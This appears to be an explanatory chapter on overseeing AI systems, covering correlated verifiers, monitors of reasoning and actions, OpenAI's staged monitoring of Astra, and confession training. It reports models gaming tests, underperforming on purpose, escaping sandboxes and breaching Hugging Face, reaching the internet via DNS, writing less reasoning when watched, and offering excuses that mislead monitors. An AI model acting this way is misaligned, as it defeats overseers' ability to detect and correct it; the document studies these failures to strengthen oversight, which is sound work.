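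In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean comes closest to a check of this kind. Someone writes every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms mechanically that each one follows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on ten open problems, with a Lean certificate for each. An overseer with a certificate doesn't need to trust any model's judgement of the steps. But the program checks only the proof of the formal statement it receives. If that statement rests on a misread definition, as one of Aletheia's solutions did, a person has to notice the mistake.

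### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose an overseer has no database or proof assistant and adds a second model as a verifier. Each of the two misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same cases, they miss 20% together, and the second verifier has added nothing. In between, with m for each verifier's miss rate and c for the correlation between their misses,

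P(both miss) = m² + c × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

Models from different companies seem to share weaknesses. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific claims along with the text, table or chart to check them against. Some of the false claims had a prominent part that the evidence supported and a less prominent part that it contradicted. All eight commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rejected these less often than ordinary false claims. On charts, the rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, from 94.8% to 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 92.5% to 87.7% for GPT-5.4. The open Qwen3 models had the same weakness at every size tested.

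Claude's better score may reflect strictness more than insight, since it also rejected more true claims. When the researchers told Gemini to be stricter, its rates of accepting true and false claims moved along a curve that passed through Claude's rates. Adding Claude to check Gemini's verdicts might therefore help an overseer little more than giving Gemini a stricter prompt. The study shows that the models share a kind of error, but it doesn't give the value of c because it doesn't report how often two models failed on the same claim.

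Repeated checks by one model probably overlap even more. In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than a single one, whereas longer reasoning helped a lot. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many rushed judgements can't replace a careful one. The voting rule may also matter, because a majority of approvals overrules a single judgement that found the flaw. DeepSeek's labelling rule instead lets a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of approvals.

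Requiring two verifiers to approve work means rejecting more good work if nobody confirms their objections. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of good work, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 19% of it. To decide whether a second verifier is worth the extra rejections, an overseer needs to know how many errors it catches that the first one missed. The overseer can't learn this from the second verifier's overall accuracy, but can measure it by planting known errors and counting how many get past both.

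### What a verifier's report leaves out

A verifier's report can be as useful to an overseer as any other separate critique, and it doesn't depend on how the model that produced the work reasoned. A verifier can check a proof just as well if the model reasoned in its activations or if the developer hides the chain of thought. For errors in finished work, separate verifiers can therefore make up for much of what overseers lose when models critique themselves in their own reasoning. They do this most reliably when they have information of their own.

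The same separation keeps the report from explaining the error. If a model answers that 17 × 24 is 398, a verifier can show that this is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68. It can't tell whether the model slipped or followed the professor's note, since the working is the same in both cases. The experts who read Aletheia's flawed proof could name the missing condition, but they could not tell from the proof alone whether the model didn't know it, forgot it, or had written several versions until one got past the verifier. An overseer would want to treat these cases differently, because another attempt may fix a slip, but a model that has learned what its verifier overlooks will keep producing work that passes.

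## Separate monitors for conduct

A verifier can approve work without any information about how the model produced it. Suppose the coding agent repairs its multiplication function properly, but runs the tests with a password it found in a colleague's files. The function now returns 408 for 17 × 24, so the verifier correctly approves it. To catch the misuse of the password, an overseer needs a monitor, which judges what the model did to get the result.

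A monitor often has no correct answer to compare with, so it has to judge conduct against the model's permissions, which may be vague or incomplete. For example, a command that uses a password can be routine in one job and a violation in another, depending on whether anyone authorised its use.

Serious misconduct is also rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a violation, and a monitor catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. In a million runs, it flags 80 violations and about 10,000 honest runs, or about 125 false alarms for every real one. Suppose a slower second check then keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms. That leaves about 170 alerts, 72 of them real violations, which is few enough for people to read.

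### Reasoning, actions or both

Some monitors read only a model's reasoning, some only its actions, and some both. Actions include commands, file changes, messages and any other tool use. The table compares what reasoning and actions can reveal about six kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Reasoning only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a server outside the task | If the text mentions it | Yes, if the monitor knows the permitted targets |
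| Adds a special rule to pass a test | If the text states the plan | Often, but it may look like a bug |
| Deliberately does badly on a test | If the text states the intention | Hardly ever |
| Considers sabotage, then decides against it | If the text mentions it | No |
| Breaks a rule without writing any reasoning | No | Yes |
| Favours one job applicant over another | Seldom | Only by comparing many cases |

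A monitor that reads reasoning can sometimes raise an alarm before the model acts, because the model writes its plan first, but the model may not write any reasoning. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

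A complete log of actions shows what a model did, regardless of what the model wrote. But it is little help in working out why the model did it. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms takes much the same actions as a weaker model doing its best.

A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the action log can also compare them. If the reasoning describes ordinary debugging while the log shows a search for passwords, the mismatch is a warning sign. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o caught many more reward hacks when it read both than when it read the actions alone.

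### How OpenAI monitors Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misalignment (conduct that departs from what the developer intends) to all customer use in which the model runs code, browses the web or operates other software. The monitoring doesn't cover conversations without tool use. OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and the model's own alignment as the main one.

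OpenAI says that this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The nearest available is an August estimate for OpenAI's internal use, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. The external system may need more or less compute, though OpenAI modelled it on the internal one.

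OpenAI described the internal system on 29 October. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), it has four stages, which use more computation as suspicion grows:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use.
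3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

Network logs are valuable here because they don't depend on anything the monitored model writes. The activation classifiers don't depend on the model's honesty either, but what they add is less certain. *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough?*, a LessWrong post, asks whether internal signals contain useful diagnostic information that simpler checks of behaviour would miss. OpenAI is still assessing whether its classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

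It therefore sends a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag to the reviewing model. Suppose the classifiers never notice a certain kind of misconduct, and it occurs in 60 separate pieces of activity. The chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample can therefore reveal a blind spot in the classifiers, but it is unlikely to stop any single case. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free context space.

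These checks usually come after the model has acted. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Although an hour is short compared with a long intrusion, it is far too long when a single command can do the damage. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend pausing an affected run automatically. A critique scaffold can go further by holding each action until a check approves it, but this also delays harmless actions.

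The attack on Hugging Face in July began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew how the attack had unfolded when it strengthened the system, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar attacks.

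An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nobody had scripted this escape, but catching it doesn't show how many others the monitors miss. METR is to assess OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company, focusing on its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

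The promise to monitor all tool use outside the company applies to Astra. For OpenAI's frontier models in general, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) refers to "selected external deployments", and OpenAI wrote in November that it monitors most internal and external settings.

### When reasoning makes a monitor worse

AISI found a case in which a monitor missed more violations when it could read the model's reasoning. In a security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra judged records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning, Exame reports.

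OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records. With about 20, the difference would be roughly four misses against ten, which could be chance. Several hundred records would rule that out. The two percentages also cover only records that contained a violation. If the monitor also flagged fewer honest runs, the reasoning may have made it more lenient overall without making it worse at telling honest runs from dishonest ones.

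AISI warns that models from the same family may fail in the same ways because they have similar blind spots. A shared blind spot for the actions can't explain the change, because the same monitor caught most of the violations when it saw the actions alone. The shared weakness would have to be in how the two models judge reasons. A closely related model may find Astra's excuses for exceeding its limits convincing.

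The length of the extra text might also have distracted the monitor. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding irrelevant text of the same length, removing only the excuses from the reasoning, or giving the records to another company's model. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which ruled out the last test. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

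In the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports a similar weakness: monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. An overseer most needs the reasoning in these cases, because the model's actions provide little evidence against an innocent explanation.

Exame mentions contrary evidence from tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions had missed. The results are compatible if the effect of reading the reasoning depends on what the model writes there. The agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment often stated its intention to cheat, which gives a monitor a reason to raise an alarm. Astra's reasoning could instead contain a defence of what it was about to do, and a monitor that read it would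 have a reason to let the action pass.

An overseer could therefore run two monitors, one that reads only actions and one that reads everything, and investigate if either raises an alarm. On AISI's records, this pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because it catches everything the action monitor catches. It would also cost more to run and raise more false alarms. Under this arrangement, a model's reasoning can trigger an alarm but can't cancel one triggered by its actions. That seems sensible when the reasoning contains only the model's own excuses, but not when it cites a permission that the monitor can look up in the instructions.

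### Flaws that consist of something missing

People have trouble with persuasive reasoning as well. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in the reasoning behind a model's moral judgements. They had GPT-4V write sound reasoning about 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They left some of these chains of reasoning intact and put one kind of flaw into each of the others. The flaws were omissions of a critical premise or step, contradictions of another part of the chain, and hallucinated details that were in neither the picture nor the text.

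Each of 800 participants read one chain and its verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
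| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of participants still reported an error. An omission raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while a contradiction or hallucination raised it by more than 50. Park and colleagues gave models the same task, and the models also caught contradictions and hallucinations well but omissions much less reliably. Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced on their own.

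Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half the participants would report an error under neutral wording, about 38% would do so under confident wording. Participants' trust in the system hardly changed. Those who agreed with a verdict also tended to report fewer errors in the reasoning behind it.

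These were online workers giving quick answers to moral questions, which Park and colleagues chose as a worst case because they have no clear right answer. A security analyst with a log of an agent's commands should do better. But reasoning that justifies an attack without mentioning the limits of the task also contains an omission, and nothing in the text looks wrong. An overseer can make the omission easier to catch by giving the monitor a list of what the reasoning should address, such as whether each target is within scope. The monitor can then look for each item instead of having to notice on its own that something is missing.

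### Confessions

In 2025, OpenAI proposed a method that brings back a separate written self-critique. After answering, the model writes a report on its own conduct, which OpenAI calls a confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty.

Suppose the coding agent gets 1 point for passing the tests and can earn another for an honest report. If it special-cases 17 × 24 and admits this, it gets both points. If it denies having done so and the grader recognises the lie, it gets only the first. The agent loses no points by admitting the trick, whereas Baker and colleagues' penalty on incriminating reasoning trained their agent to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

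The incentive depends on the grader. If q is the chance that it recognises a false denial and f the chance that it wrongly rejects a true admission, the report earns on average

denial = 1 − q

admission = 1 − f

Training favours the admission only if f is smaller than q. This should hold for the special rule, because the grader can find the rule in the code. It may not hold for deliberate underperformance, because the grader has only a poor result to judge from, so it will seldom identify a denial as false and may not accept a true admission. Confessions are therefore easiest to train for misconduct that a good monitor of actions could also find. For hidden misconduct, the method relies on honesty carrying over from cases the grader can check.

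An honest model's report can also be wrong because the model lacks knowledge. A model that calculates 17 × 4 as 58 and doesn't detect the error will honestly report that it made no mistake. If the professor's note influenced its answer in a way it couldn't detect, its report will leave out the note. A model that has misunderstood its permissions may describe its actions accurately and still report no violation, so a report is more useful if it lists the actions as well as the model's verdict on them.

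A direct question can sometimes reveal more than a model's reasoning did, as when Mythos 5 answered that attacking would harm real people. But GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its work, which thezvi discusses, show that a model can know about an obstacle and still leave it out of its report. Those are ordinary reports, which training may reward for pleasing the user, so they don't show that confessions fail.

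Error rates for confessions are easy to misread. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 20% of runs, and 4% of all runs contain a violation that it doesn't confess. The model has concealed one in five of its violations, even though 4% looks small. An overseer deciding how far to trust a clean report also needs to know what share of clean reports are false. Here that share is 4 in 84, if the model never confesses to something it didn't do.

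A confession is a critique with its own record, and it can contain specific claims for an overseer to check, such as "I added a rule for 17 and 24". The model under suspicion writes it with its earlier work in context. That model is less independent than a fresh critic but has more information, because its context may include a shortcut that the finished work doesn't reveal. A program can hold back the answer until someone has read the confession, but it can't block actions that the agent took before writing it.

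### What the watched model has to supply

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the relevant parts in a form the monitor can interpret. Heavy compression, latent reasoning and greater control over the chain of thought all make this less likely. A confession can work without readable reasoning, since even a model that reasons entirely in its activations can write a report afterwards. It does require that the model can identify what it did and reports it honestly.

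Monitoring a model's actions doesn't depend on the model being honest or its reasoning being readable, so it is the most dependable of these options as models do more reasoning without writing it down. It is also the easiest for outsiders to run. A company that uses an agent on its own systems can log every command, even if the developer hides the raw reasoning. But the monitor still needs clear rules about what the agent is allowed to do, and a model that can plan without writing can also choose steps that each look routine. Actions reveal almost nothing about deliberate underperformance, so to detect it an overseer has to rely on reasoning, a confession or activation classifiers, whose value is still uncertain.

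Candour is also hard to test. OpenAI examined six models in November and found that, in one test, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real Codex use that it analysed. A model that confesses when it suspects a test might not confess in ordinary work, so an overseer can't assume that an honesty rate measured in tests applies there. Suspicion can also change what an agent does, but a complete log records its actions in both settings.
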